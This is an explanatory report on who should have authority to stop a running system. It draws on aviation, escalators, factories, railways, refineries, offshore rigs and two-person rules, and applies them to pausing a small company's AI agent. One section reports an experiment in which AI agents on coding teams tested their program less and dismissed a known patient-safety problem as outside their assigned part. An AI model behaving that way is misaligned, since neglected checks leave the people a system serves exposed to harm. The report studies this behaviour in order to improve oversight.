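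The argument for letting only the captain decide to stop is that everyone knows who decides and a new first officer may judge badly, but this rule can delay the stop. Code7700 illustrates the delay by allowing one second for a pilot to assess a problem and one second to start braking, with extra time whenever a decision passes between the pilots. The first column of times below comes from the article's examples, and the other two apply the same assumptions to the less restrictive rules.

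| Who is flying | Who sees the problem | Captain alone decides | First officer may abort own takeoff | Either may call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Captain | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Captain | First officer | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| First officer | Captain | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| First officer | First officer | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

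On these assumptions, all the time saved comes from letting the person at the controls act on what they see. Letting the other pilot order a stop saves no more time, because somebody still has to hear the call and respond. The table doesn't account for the extra time a captain may need in practice to judge a report such as "engine overheating" rather than obey the word "abort".

At 120 knots, an aircraft covers about 200 feet (60 metres) a second, so a three-second delay uses about 600 feet (180 metres) of runway. Pilots who abandon a takeoff must begin to stop by a speed called V1, which they calculate before each takeoff. In the article's example of a fully loaded Gulfstream on a runway of the minimum length, braking at V1 leaves a little over 400 feet to spare. Braking two seconds later takes another 500 feet, so the aircraft runs off the end.

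Stopping can therefore be more dangerous than continuing, so crews need a stronger reason to stop as the aircraft speeds up. Below roughly 80 to 100 knots, many operators tell pilots to stop for any fault or warning. Above that, pilots should continue unless an engine has failed or something else threatens safe control of the aircraft. The rule depends on speed because an unnecessary stop carries little risk at walking pace but can be fatal near V1. Similarly, the example company could let anyone halt the agent before it starts moving customer records between databases, but allow a halt partway through only for specified faults.

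In 2008, the captain of a Kalitta Air cargo 747 made a false stop during takeoff at Brussels. Five seconds after V1, a bird went into one engine, which banged loudly and recovered at once. Two seconds later the captain pulled back the power on all four engines. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and broke into three pieces, though all five people on board escaped unhurt. Under Kalitta's rules only the captain could decide to stop, and Code7700 suggests that a captain in that position is more prone to indecision and second-guessing than one whose crew can confirm the decision.

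A US Airways takeoff at Philadelphia in 2014 went wrong under the same kind of rule. The first officer noticed that the displays no longer showed the speeds the crew needed for takeoff, but she said nothing because she assumed the captain would not continue without them. He did continue, then lost confidence in the aircraft after lifting the nose and put it back on the runway, and the nose gear collapsed. Albright believes that if the airline had trained her to order a stop, the aircraft would have stopped harmlessly at low speed. Nobody can check this, and the captain had already dismissed her warning about the engine settings.

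Sharing the authority brings a different danger, because two pilots may work the controls against each other. In 2017, a captain in training was taking off from Michigan in an Ameristar jet, beside an instructor who was legally in command. The trainee pulled back to lift off, but the jet did not respond because part of the tail had jammed. He called "abort" about ten seconds after V1. The instructor told him not to, since the rules required pilots to continue the takeoff after V1, but the trainee had already begun braking, and the instructor helped him instead of taking the controls. The aircraft ran off the runway, and all 116 people on board survived without serious injury. The NTSB concluded that the result could have been catastrophic if the instructor had taken over.

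The trainee was right to break the rule because the aircraft could not fly. The passengers survived because both pilots carried out the same decision once it was under way, even though the pilot in command disagreed with it. A company that lets anyone shut down its agent needs a similar convention, or the engineer may restore the agent's payment access while an operator is still revoking it.

### Breaking off a landing

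Crews have more latitude with a go-around, in which the pilots abandon a landing, add power, climb away and try again. They can usually do this until they deploy reverse thrust to slow the aircraft on the runway. A go-around resembles pausing the agent, since the crew gives up one attempt but keeps the aircraft flying.

Airline policies differ on who decides whether to go around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, say it is the captain or whichever pilot is flying, depending on the company. First officers do make some of these decisions. In one group of pilots surveyed about a past go-around, 84% had personally made the decision but only 64% were captains, so at least a fifth of the group made it without being captain.

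Crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and pilots are more likely to lose control during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis therefore say that a crew should go around only when landing would be riskier. A go-around still leaves a much wider margin for error than rejecting a takeoff near V1, where a crew that decides wrongly cannot try again.

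### Why crews continue unstable approaches

An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not ready to land. Most airlines then require a go-around. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that commissioned the 2017 project, about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, in every 100,000 approaches, crews would continue about 3,880 of the 4,000 unstable ones.

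The 2017 project aimed to explain the 3% figure, which comes from earlier studies of airline operations. The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis worked, surveyed 2,340 pilots online about their most recent unstable approach. Over the past five years, some had always gone around and others had always continued to land. Pilots who had done both were randomly assigned to recall one or the other, so that differences between the two decisions would not merely reflect different kinds of pilot.

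Among the randomly assigned pilots, those recalling a go-around rated the risk of the approach at 4.2 on a six-point scale, against 2.4 for those recalling a landing. This was the widest gap between the two groups. The pilots who landed also reported weaker gut feelings of threat and had been less prepared for the possibility of going around. Many thought their company's criteria were unrealistic.

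Whether the crew talked about going around also mattered. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Fewer than half of the crews who landed had discussed a go-around. Pilots who landed were also more likely to report feeling pressured by the crew to land and inhibited about challenging the cockpit's authority structure.

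Yet both groups gave almost the same rating, about 4.9 out of 6, for their general willingness to challenge a colleague. Pilots who see themselves as willing to speak up evidently do not always do so when a warning is needed. Fear of punishment also explains little, since only 4% to 7% of the randomly assigned pilots said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while almost half said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches.

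Random assignment determined which event each pilot recalled, but it could not make the events alike. The go-arounds had involved more wind shear, worse visibility and more slippery runways, so bad conditions may have caused both the prompting and the go-around. The pilots were also describing events about three years old, and those who had landed tended to regret it, which may have coloured their memories.

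Not every crew among the 97% who continue has missed a stop in the sense used for the example company. Many unstable approaches carry little risk, and most end in an ordinary landing. But crews also learn to disregard the rule when they continue and land normally. Blajev and Curtis describe a new normal in which pilots expect to continue, managers tolerate it and the policy exists only on paper.

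The managers knew little about it. Of 128 in a parallel survey, only about a third claimed to know the industry's compliance rate, and those who offered a figure guessed 20% on average. They put their own companies at 34%. Too few managers responded to represent the industry, though the researchers suspect that those who did were more concerned than the rest. Many airlines' monitoring also reports an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, while the rule requires pilots to go around for a single breach. A founder would be equally uninformed if they told operators to pause the agent after three wrong refunds but never asked how often operators saw three and carried on.

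A couple of airlines told the researchers off the record that their crews complied almost every time, so the low rate is not inevitable. The researchers did not verify these accounts.

Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts where possible, since they leave less room for argument and don't depend on a junior pilot's courage to speak up. They also favour calls that a pilot must make on every approach over calls made only when something is wrong. If a pilot speaks only when there is a problem, silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem or that the pilot was afraid to mention it. A compulsory call of "stable" or "unstable" removes that ambiguity. The company would get the same benefit if an operator posted the result of a refund check every morning, even when the check found nothing wrong.

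### The first officer who asked once

Before dawn on 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo aircraft was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions, with the first officer flying. The wing flaps extended only partly on one side and not at all on the other. Both pilots had been trained to go around in that situation, but neither called for a go-around. *Assert Yourself* (Werfelman, 2011) describes what followed from the NTSB's investigation.

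The captain tried to fix the flaps without discussing a plan. Neither pilot watched the airspeed closely enough, and the stall warning went off several times. The first officer asked whether she should go around, and the captain said no. At 700 feet he took the controls. At 500 feet, with the aircraft descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute, an automated "pull up" warning sounded. The captain continued the approach, and they crashed short of the runway. He was seriously injured, and she had minor injuries.

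She told investigators that she had trusted him to have a good reason. After he took over, she was still worried and felt she should call for a go-around again, but she said nothing and could not explain why. The captain had nearly 14,000 flight hours, and colleagues called him a "guru". She had about 2,100 hours and little experience flying in ice. The NTSB attributed her silence to the steep gradient between them.

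Her wording also mattered. She asked a question as a way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". Other captains recalled that she often asked about things she already knew how to do, so this captain may have taken the question as a request for reassurance. It also left the decision to him, although she was flying and could have added power herself. If the airline's rule had been that either pilot could say "go around" and the other had to comply, she would not have had to argue, but she would still have had to say it to a man she believed knew better.

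In Houston in 1996, a Continental captain rejected a first officer's request to go around, and the first officer did not press the point. In an older survey of 249 British airline pilots, cited by the NTSB, nearly 40% of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience.

### Whether training changes what people do

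The first officer at Lubbock had taken CRM training that did not include acting out a disagreement. The NTSB asked for compulsory role play or simulator exercises in which first officers would practise pressing a concern and captains would practise welcoming it. It reasoned that a lecture can teach people that they should speak up without making them able to do it.

Helmreich and colleagues cite audits in which observers watched crews on ordinary flights, where the pilots were not being examined. The observers found that training changed behaviour as intended when it included full simulated flights and regular refreshers. Watching ordinary flights tests the training better than a course questionnaire or a graded simulator session, where pilots know what the examiner wants.

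The benefits of crew resource management (CRM) training do not reach everyone, and they fade. Surveys several years later found that pilots had become less accepting of its basic ideas, even with refresher courses. A small group at every airline rejected CRM from the start, and remedial courses did little to change their minds. Training from the US also worked less well in countries where questioning a superior is considered disrespectful. In a small team, a course may be least likely to change a founder who scoffs at being contradicted.

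Nobody has shown directly that CRM prevents crashes. Helmreich and colleagues thought accident rates could never show whether it does, because accidents are so rare and training programmes so varied. Pollitt and colleagues reached a similar position in 2026, citing two large reviews of training across several industries. Trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither review could establish whether organisations became safer. Pollitt and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed newer trials.

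They also describe much current training as a box-ticking exercise, delivered by lecture or e-learning with no chance to practise as a team. Smaller operators often lack the staff to develop their own course, so they buy one that may not suit their work. According to a study they cite, many first officers still hesitate to speak up when the captain has not made it feel safe.

These evaluations treat CRM as a package, so they cannot isolate the effect of assertiveness practice or of graded challenges, in which a junior pilot moves by agreed steps from a question to a firm instruction. Blajev and Curtis recommend calls that repeat and escalate until the problem is gone, like the automatic warnings that keep sounding as an aircraft nears the ground. They argue that a single call raises awareness only for a moment. This is plausible, and nobody at Lubbock made the second call that was needed,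 but the captain there also flew on through several automatic warnings. An escalating challenge works only if the other person has to obey it at some point.

### How far a small company resembles a cockpit

The example company lacks most of what makes the airline arrangement work. Two pilots who have never met can fly together because they have learned the same procedures, use the same words and have practised emergencies in a simulator. The company's operators have no standard phrase for asking the founder to stop the system, so the founder may not realise that "refunds look a bit odd today" is such a request. The company could agree on a phrase in an afternoon. It could also rehearse a refusal by having the founder play down an invented fault while an operator insists on a stop, though neither measure would come close to an airline's training.

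Pilots can also point to speed, height and rate of descent on instruments that both can see, and the company's manual states when these are unacceptable. Perez argues that the hazards of AI agents are much harder to recognise than those of older machines, and that the knowledge needed to intervene is scarcer. Five double refunds are easy to count, but an operator who notices a gradual change in how the agent treats complaints may have only an impression to set against the engineer's confidence.

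Other differences make stopping easier for the company. A needless pause does little harm, whereas a needless stop near V1 can wreck an aircraft, and the company usually has minutes to decide where a crew has seconds. The airline argument for a single decision-maker is therefore weaker for pausing an agent than for rejecting a takeoff. It is stronger when two people might give the agent conflicting instructions.

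Pilots share their passengers' physical danger, which gives them a strong reason to speak up, yet the first officer at Lubbock asked only once. An operator who has watched the agent work well for months, and who risks only the founder's goodwill, has less reason to ask a second time.

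## What happens when any worker may stop the machine

If any worker may stop the machine, the person who notices a fault doesn't have to persuade a superior first. Anyone within reach of an escalator's emergency button can stop the escalator. Car factories, railways and refineries also accept warnings from the people nearest the danger, but they leave more of the final decision to someone else.

### The escalator at Davis station

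Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. None of the passers-by pressed the marked stop button. The escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

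These riders had both the authority and the capability to stop the escalator. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, said afterwards that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The two who pulled at McCluskey had noticed that he needed help, but they tried to free him instead of stopping the escalator.

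The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. She went to hospital with what the MBTA described as a hand injury (Axios, 2026).

Two incidents cannot show that the campaign worked. The person who pressed the button in July was directly ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to the television station WHDH in *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). By contrast, many of the people who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase. Riders may also have learned about the button from news of his death rather than from the campaign.

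Boston's passengers had used these buttons before. NBC10 Boston reported that somebody in a crowd pressed one when an escalator failed in 2011. CBS News reported that a passenger found and pressed one at Back Bay station in 2021, when an escalator ran backwards and nine people went to hospital. In June 2026, passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone's loose clothing, and firefighters freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Nobody has counted how often riders see a trapped person and do nothing, and news outlets are less likely to report a prompt stop that prevents an injury.

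### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists would attribute some of the inaction in February to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* summarises the usual explanation, which is that bystanders divide the responsibility to help among themselves, so each additional bystander reduces everyone's share.

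In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students in separate rooms heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

If the listeners acted independently, extra bystanders made almost no difference to the victim's chances of getting help in this experiment. When five people each have a 31% probability of acting, at least one of them acts 84% of the time. For two people at 62%, the figure is 86%. If each of the five had been as likely to act as a lone listener, at least one would almost certainly have responded.

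Those students could not see one another. People who can see each other may also fall into pluralistic ignorance, taking one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* lists this and fear of embarrassment among the reasons people hold back. It also cites a meta-analysis in which other bystanders had less effect when people perceived the situation as dangerous. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so what happened to McCluskey was unusual.

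Double refunds are not visibly dangerous, so the effect could be stronger at the five-person company than in a street fight. It can also be subtle. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, about 1,560 participants read about an attack with either one witness or several. Those who read about several witnesses rated the attack as slightly less severe (6.34 against 6.53) and the bystander as slightly less responsible (5.14 against 5.45), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to help the victim or call the police. The scene was imagined, and people may behave differently in a real one.

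If an operator posts "refunds look odd" in a chat that all five members read, each may assume the engineer is dealing with it. A message asking the engineer by name to look within ten minutes is harder to ignore.

### What an open button costs

An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off balance. For ordinary halts, engineers provide a "glide stop", which slows the steps to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres). According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make people fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

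When everyone present can press the stop button, it is also hard to establish who stopped the machine. Perez illustrates how responsibility can become untraceable with a 1997 case against the department store Saks, in which a Maryland court refused to infer from an escalator accident that the operator had been negligent.

A team can avoid both problems with an AI agent. The engineer can build the equivalent of a glide stop, which lets the agent finish the refund in progress but start no others, and can give each team member a separate login so that the company knows who stopped the agent. The team should use the log to help find out what that person saw. If the founder uses it mainly to assign blame for lost sales, people will soon learn not to press the button.

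### What a pull on Toyota's cord does

Toyota's assembly workers have a cord, or in some plants a button, for reporting a problem such as a missing bolt. Pulling the cord lights up the worker's station on an overhead board, called an andon, and plays a tune that summons the team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the station, though people often describe the cord as a power to stop the line. If the leader solves the problem before the car reaches that point, or judges that it can wait, the leader pulls the cord again to cancel the call. Otherwise that section of the line stops automatically.

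A worker can start the countdown without anyone's agreement, and the line stops unless the leader decides to keep it running. It therefore stops even if the leader is away or cannot decide. By contrast, if a worker can only recommend a shutdown to the founder and the founder is absent, the machine keeps running.

In a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina (1992) reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Asking for help is therefore routine, and a false alarm leads only to a short visit from the leader. But the arrangement depends on the leader being a few steps away and the car staying in one station long enough for someone to look at it.

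The five-person company could copy the countdown. An operator would press a button marked "problem", and the agent would pause ten minutes later unless the engineer or the founder looked at the evidence and cancelled the pause. On the Tuesday when the founder was flying, the agent would have paused without anyone needing to reach the founder. Ten minutes would be too long if the agent were deleting customer records, so the operator would still need a way to halt it immediately.

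### How the passenger alarm became a message

Railways gave their staff strong stopping powers, and as with Toyota's cord, the default was to stop. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which required everyone from engine drivers to gatekeepers to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels as a warning. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal.

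Passengers' power to stop a train has varied more. An 1868 law required only that they be able to communicate with the crew. By 1933, the handle in the carriage was marked with an instruction to pull it to stop the train and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

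The change takes account of what a passenger may not know. A passenger who sees smoke has good evidence of a fire, but stopping in a tunnel may trap everyone with it. The driver and controllers know more about the track ahead and the trains behind. Misuse is another reason not to connect every handle directly to the brakes. The British operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

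But an alarm that only sends a message relies on somebody answering. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but investigators found that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". The passengers could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm also worked at Clapham Common ten years later, where about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel.

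If operators can only report problems, whoever receives the reports has to acknowledge them quickly and say what will happen next. A finance manager who reports missing money and hears nothing might freeze the company's whole payment account, which would also block wages and payments to suppliers.

### Why a refinery separates recommending from ordering

At a refinery, even a justified stop can cause an accident. The equipment holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve may release it. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal does not shut down the equipment.

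In August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe and kept the unit running for more than two hours while they looked for its source. The pipe then ruptured and caught fire. Chevron already had a policy allowing employees to stop unsafe work. Under California's refinery standard, which took effect in October 2017, employers must let any employee who sees a process safety hazard recommend shutting down all or part of a unit. They must also let the qualified operator who runs that unit order the shutdown.

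This graded arrangement differs from one in which workers advise a distant manager. The operator in charge is on site, is trained to carry out the shutdown and needs no approval from above. Workers also have a recognised right to recommend a shutdown, so they don't depend on the operator's goodwill to raise the subject. The operator can still reject a sound recommendation.

Experts can still make bad decisions. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms indicated high pressure before a toxic gas release killed four workers. The control room staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. An engineer who has seen many harmless glitches could similarly dismiss an operator's report of double refunds as another glitch.

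The refinery rule, that a qualified person must order the shutdown, suits an AI agent only when stopping it is risky, such as when it is partway through moving customer records. Pausing an agent that answers messages and pays refunds carries little of that risk, so requiring a qualified person to order every pause would add delay without making the pause safer.

### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

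On 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline system. Staff on both continued production after learning of the fire, and their oil helped feed it. Claymore's manager kept producing while he consulted managers on shore.

Each platform's manager was legally in charge of it and could have stopped production. The managers of Claymore and Tartan had clear enough authority to act on a fire on their own platforms, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found them ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform connected to theirs. Ruptured gas pipelines did much of the damage to Piper Alpha, and no shutdown could have emptied them quickly, so it is hard to say how many lives an earlier stop would have saved.

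Small companies have connected systems too. If one agent approves returns and another pays refunds, the person watching the first may see nothing wrong while the second pays every customer twice. Somebody needs permission to stop an agent because of what is happening at a later step.

On Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, everyone had authority to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, the crew and staff from the oil company BP explained away abnormal readings from a pressure test and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died. The federal offshore regulator's investigation, published in 2011, listed the failure to stop work after multiple warnings as a contributing cause. As with the pilots who stayed silent in the cockpit, permission to object did not ensure that people would object.

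The second problem arose after the explosions. A manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and a captain took charge in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's investigation found no immediate handover between them. The captain asked the manager's permission to use the emergency disconnect, which should have separated the rig from the well. The Coast Guard concluded that confusion over who was in command may have affected the decision to activate it. The disconnect then failed, so an earlier decision might not have saved the rig.

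A rule that the engineer normally runs the agent and the founder takes over "in an emergency" could cause the same confusion, because they may disagree about when an emergency has begun.

### Stop-work programmes and fear of blame

Companies in dangerous industries often have stop-work programmes, in which they tell every employee to halt a job that looks unsafe and promise not to punish them for it. The number of stops is a poor measure of whether such a programme works, because a site with none may be very safe or may have workers who are afraid to stop a job.

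A survey on Deepwater Horizon came closer to measuring that fear. Reviewers commissioned by Transocean, the rig's owner, questioned the crew in March 2010, about five weeks before the blowout. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still considered the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. Because the figure reflects what crew members thought about their colleagues, it does not show how many were afraid themselves, or whether fear kept anyone quiet on the day of the blowout.

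US offshore rules issued in 2013 require operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Operators must also identify one person on each facility who has ultimate authority at any given time, and that person decides when work may resume.

Protection from retaliation is meant to make a promise that any worker may stop the machine credible. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers who refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected their refusal.

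The protection applies only if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has too little time to use the normal complaints process and, where possible, has already asked the employer to fix the danger. An operator who pauses an agent to prevent double refunds would not meet the first condition, even if the pause was sensible. A worker who suffers retaliation generally has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department.

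A small company therefore has to supply most of the protection itself. The founder could promise in writing that nobody will lose pay, shifts or standing for pausing the system in good faith. People will judge that promise by what happens after the first needless pause, especially if it falls on a busy sales day.

### Naming a safety lead

Telling everyone that they are responsible may do little to counter diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared this remedy with others in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), but they tested teams of AI agents rather than people, and the agents had to build a safe system rather than shut one down. The experiment is still useful here because it varied who was responsible for safety while keeping the task the same.

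In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, could not both be met. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

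Ordinary teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. It was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents on teams were less likely to test the finished program and therefore less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they found the problem, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as outside their assigned part.

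The researchers then tried three ways of assigning responsibility for the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility and fix any problem they saw did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager for a decision. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, worked better. It was effective on three models and uneven on the other two. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

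The table gives estimates across all five models. The last column is the share of each gain that a statistical analysis attributed to testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
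| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to check the whole program and act on the result. The document hardly changed how often agents did this, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. In this task, extra caution means treating more patients, which makes the program cost more.

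The evidence that performance improved is stronger than the evidence for why. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not whether a team tested its program, so a third factor could have influenced both the testing and the score. Another Claude model identified these behaviours from the agents' transcripts. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the lead and the document together again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for the gap on only one of the five models. All the models came from one company, and the experiment included nothing like an operator's fear of annoying the founder.

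The result is only suggestive for people, but it fits the escalator and offshore cases. The example company could let all five members pause the agent, but name one operator to check the refunds every day and act on any problem, including faults in the part the engineer built. The finance manager could cover the operator's days off, provided the two agree in advance who is on duty.

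## Two-person rules for starting, stopping and restarting

A named safety lead can still misjudge a fault or act in bad faith. For some actions, organisations require two people to agree so that they don't depend on one person. This works well when the action itself is dangerous, but if the danger comes from failing to act, as with a faulty AI agent, the rule can leave the agent running.

### What missile crews and key holders guard against

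US Air Force officers who control land-based nuclear missiles work in two-person crews. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that after the president orders a launch, the crew first uses a code to enable the missile. Both members then turn their keys and launch switches at the same moment, which sends the missile one "launch vote". The missile needs votes from two separate crews, so at least four people have to take part. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

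The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the purpose of the two-person rule as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The rule therefore covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. It does not protect against two people making the same mistake or planning sabotage together.

It also creates a risk that one crew could block a launch the president has ordered. The Air Force has spare crews to prevent this. Wiese reports that several control centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the crews underground are compromised.

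Custodians of cryptographic keys use a similar rule. A master key lets computers check that the top level of the internet's address directory is genuine, and anyone who misused it could forge entries. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the key. The key can still be used if four officers are ill or travelling, and five would have to refuse to block its use. The officers must have no affiliation with the bodies that run the directory, and they must come from separate organisations, so no single boss can pressure three of them. The five-person company cannot match this independence, since everyone there works for the founder.

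### Acting together, checking and vetoing

People use "two-person rule" to mean joint action, an independent check or a veto. Joint action, such as turning two keys, proves that two people took part but not that either of them thought about it. In an independent check, each person examines the evidence separately and reaches a conclusion before they compare. A veto lets a person block an action by refusing to join in.

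A team can have any of these without the others. If the engineer and an operator must both approve a restart of the agent, each has a veto, but the operator may just take the engineer's word that the fault is fixed. If an operator checks the engineer's repair but the engineer may ignore the result, the team has an independent check without a veto.

Missile crews act jointly and check that the order is authentic, but nobody asks them whether it is wise. The president makes that judgement and, as the political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS, does not need a second person's approval. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, says that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers who doubt its legality may press the president to change it. One argument for this arrangement is speed, since some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming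 missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide.

Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. At the company, a two-person rule for restarts would restrain only the staff if the founder could always order a restart alone.

### Why the same rule makes stopping harder

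When an action needs two people, either can prevent it. A two-person rule for launching a missile keeps it in its silo if the two disagree, but the same rule for shutting down an agent keeps the agent running. Suppose the founder and the engineer must both agree to a pause. The operator shows them five double refunds, and the founder wants to stop the agent. The engineer, who built the agent and may be the last person to believe it is broken, thinks it is a passing glitch. Without the engineer's agreement, the agent keeps issuing refunds.

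A two-person rule therefore favours whatever happens when nobody agrees. Before copying one from another field, a team should ask what that is.

The history of presidential control includes a change of this kind. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the directive of July 1945 that sent the atomic bombs to Japan. It told the air force to drop the first bomb once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it, and President Truman took no part in drafting it. Under that directive, the bombing would continue unless someone intervened. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman alone stopped it by ordering that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority.

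Even the Air Force's 2013 instruction let personnel depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security.

### Whether a second watcher finds more faults

The case for two people also assumes that the second will notice things the first misses. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have tested this assumption with simulated automation.

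In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, do three tasks in a mock chemical plant. One was to check an automated controller's decisions by opening the raw readings behind them. Half the participants believed they alone were responsible for this task, and the other half believed a partner was doing it in parallel. The controller made 144 decisions over 48 minutes, all correct.

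People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those with a partner checked 85. In each pair, at least one partner checked 125 decisions on average, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If both partners had checked as many decisions as people working alone and chosen independently which to check, they would have covered about 137. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more, while those with partners checked slightly less.

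The controller never failed, so this experiment measured effort rather than faults caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that paired monitors each caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and that the pair together did no better than one person. In other pairs, participants expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They each monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

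A later experiment was more favourable to pairs. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search 320 blurred images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E. Some worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. When neither inspector could see the other's marks, nobody reduced their effort. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, although pairs raised more false alarms (3.0 against 1.6 per session).

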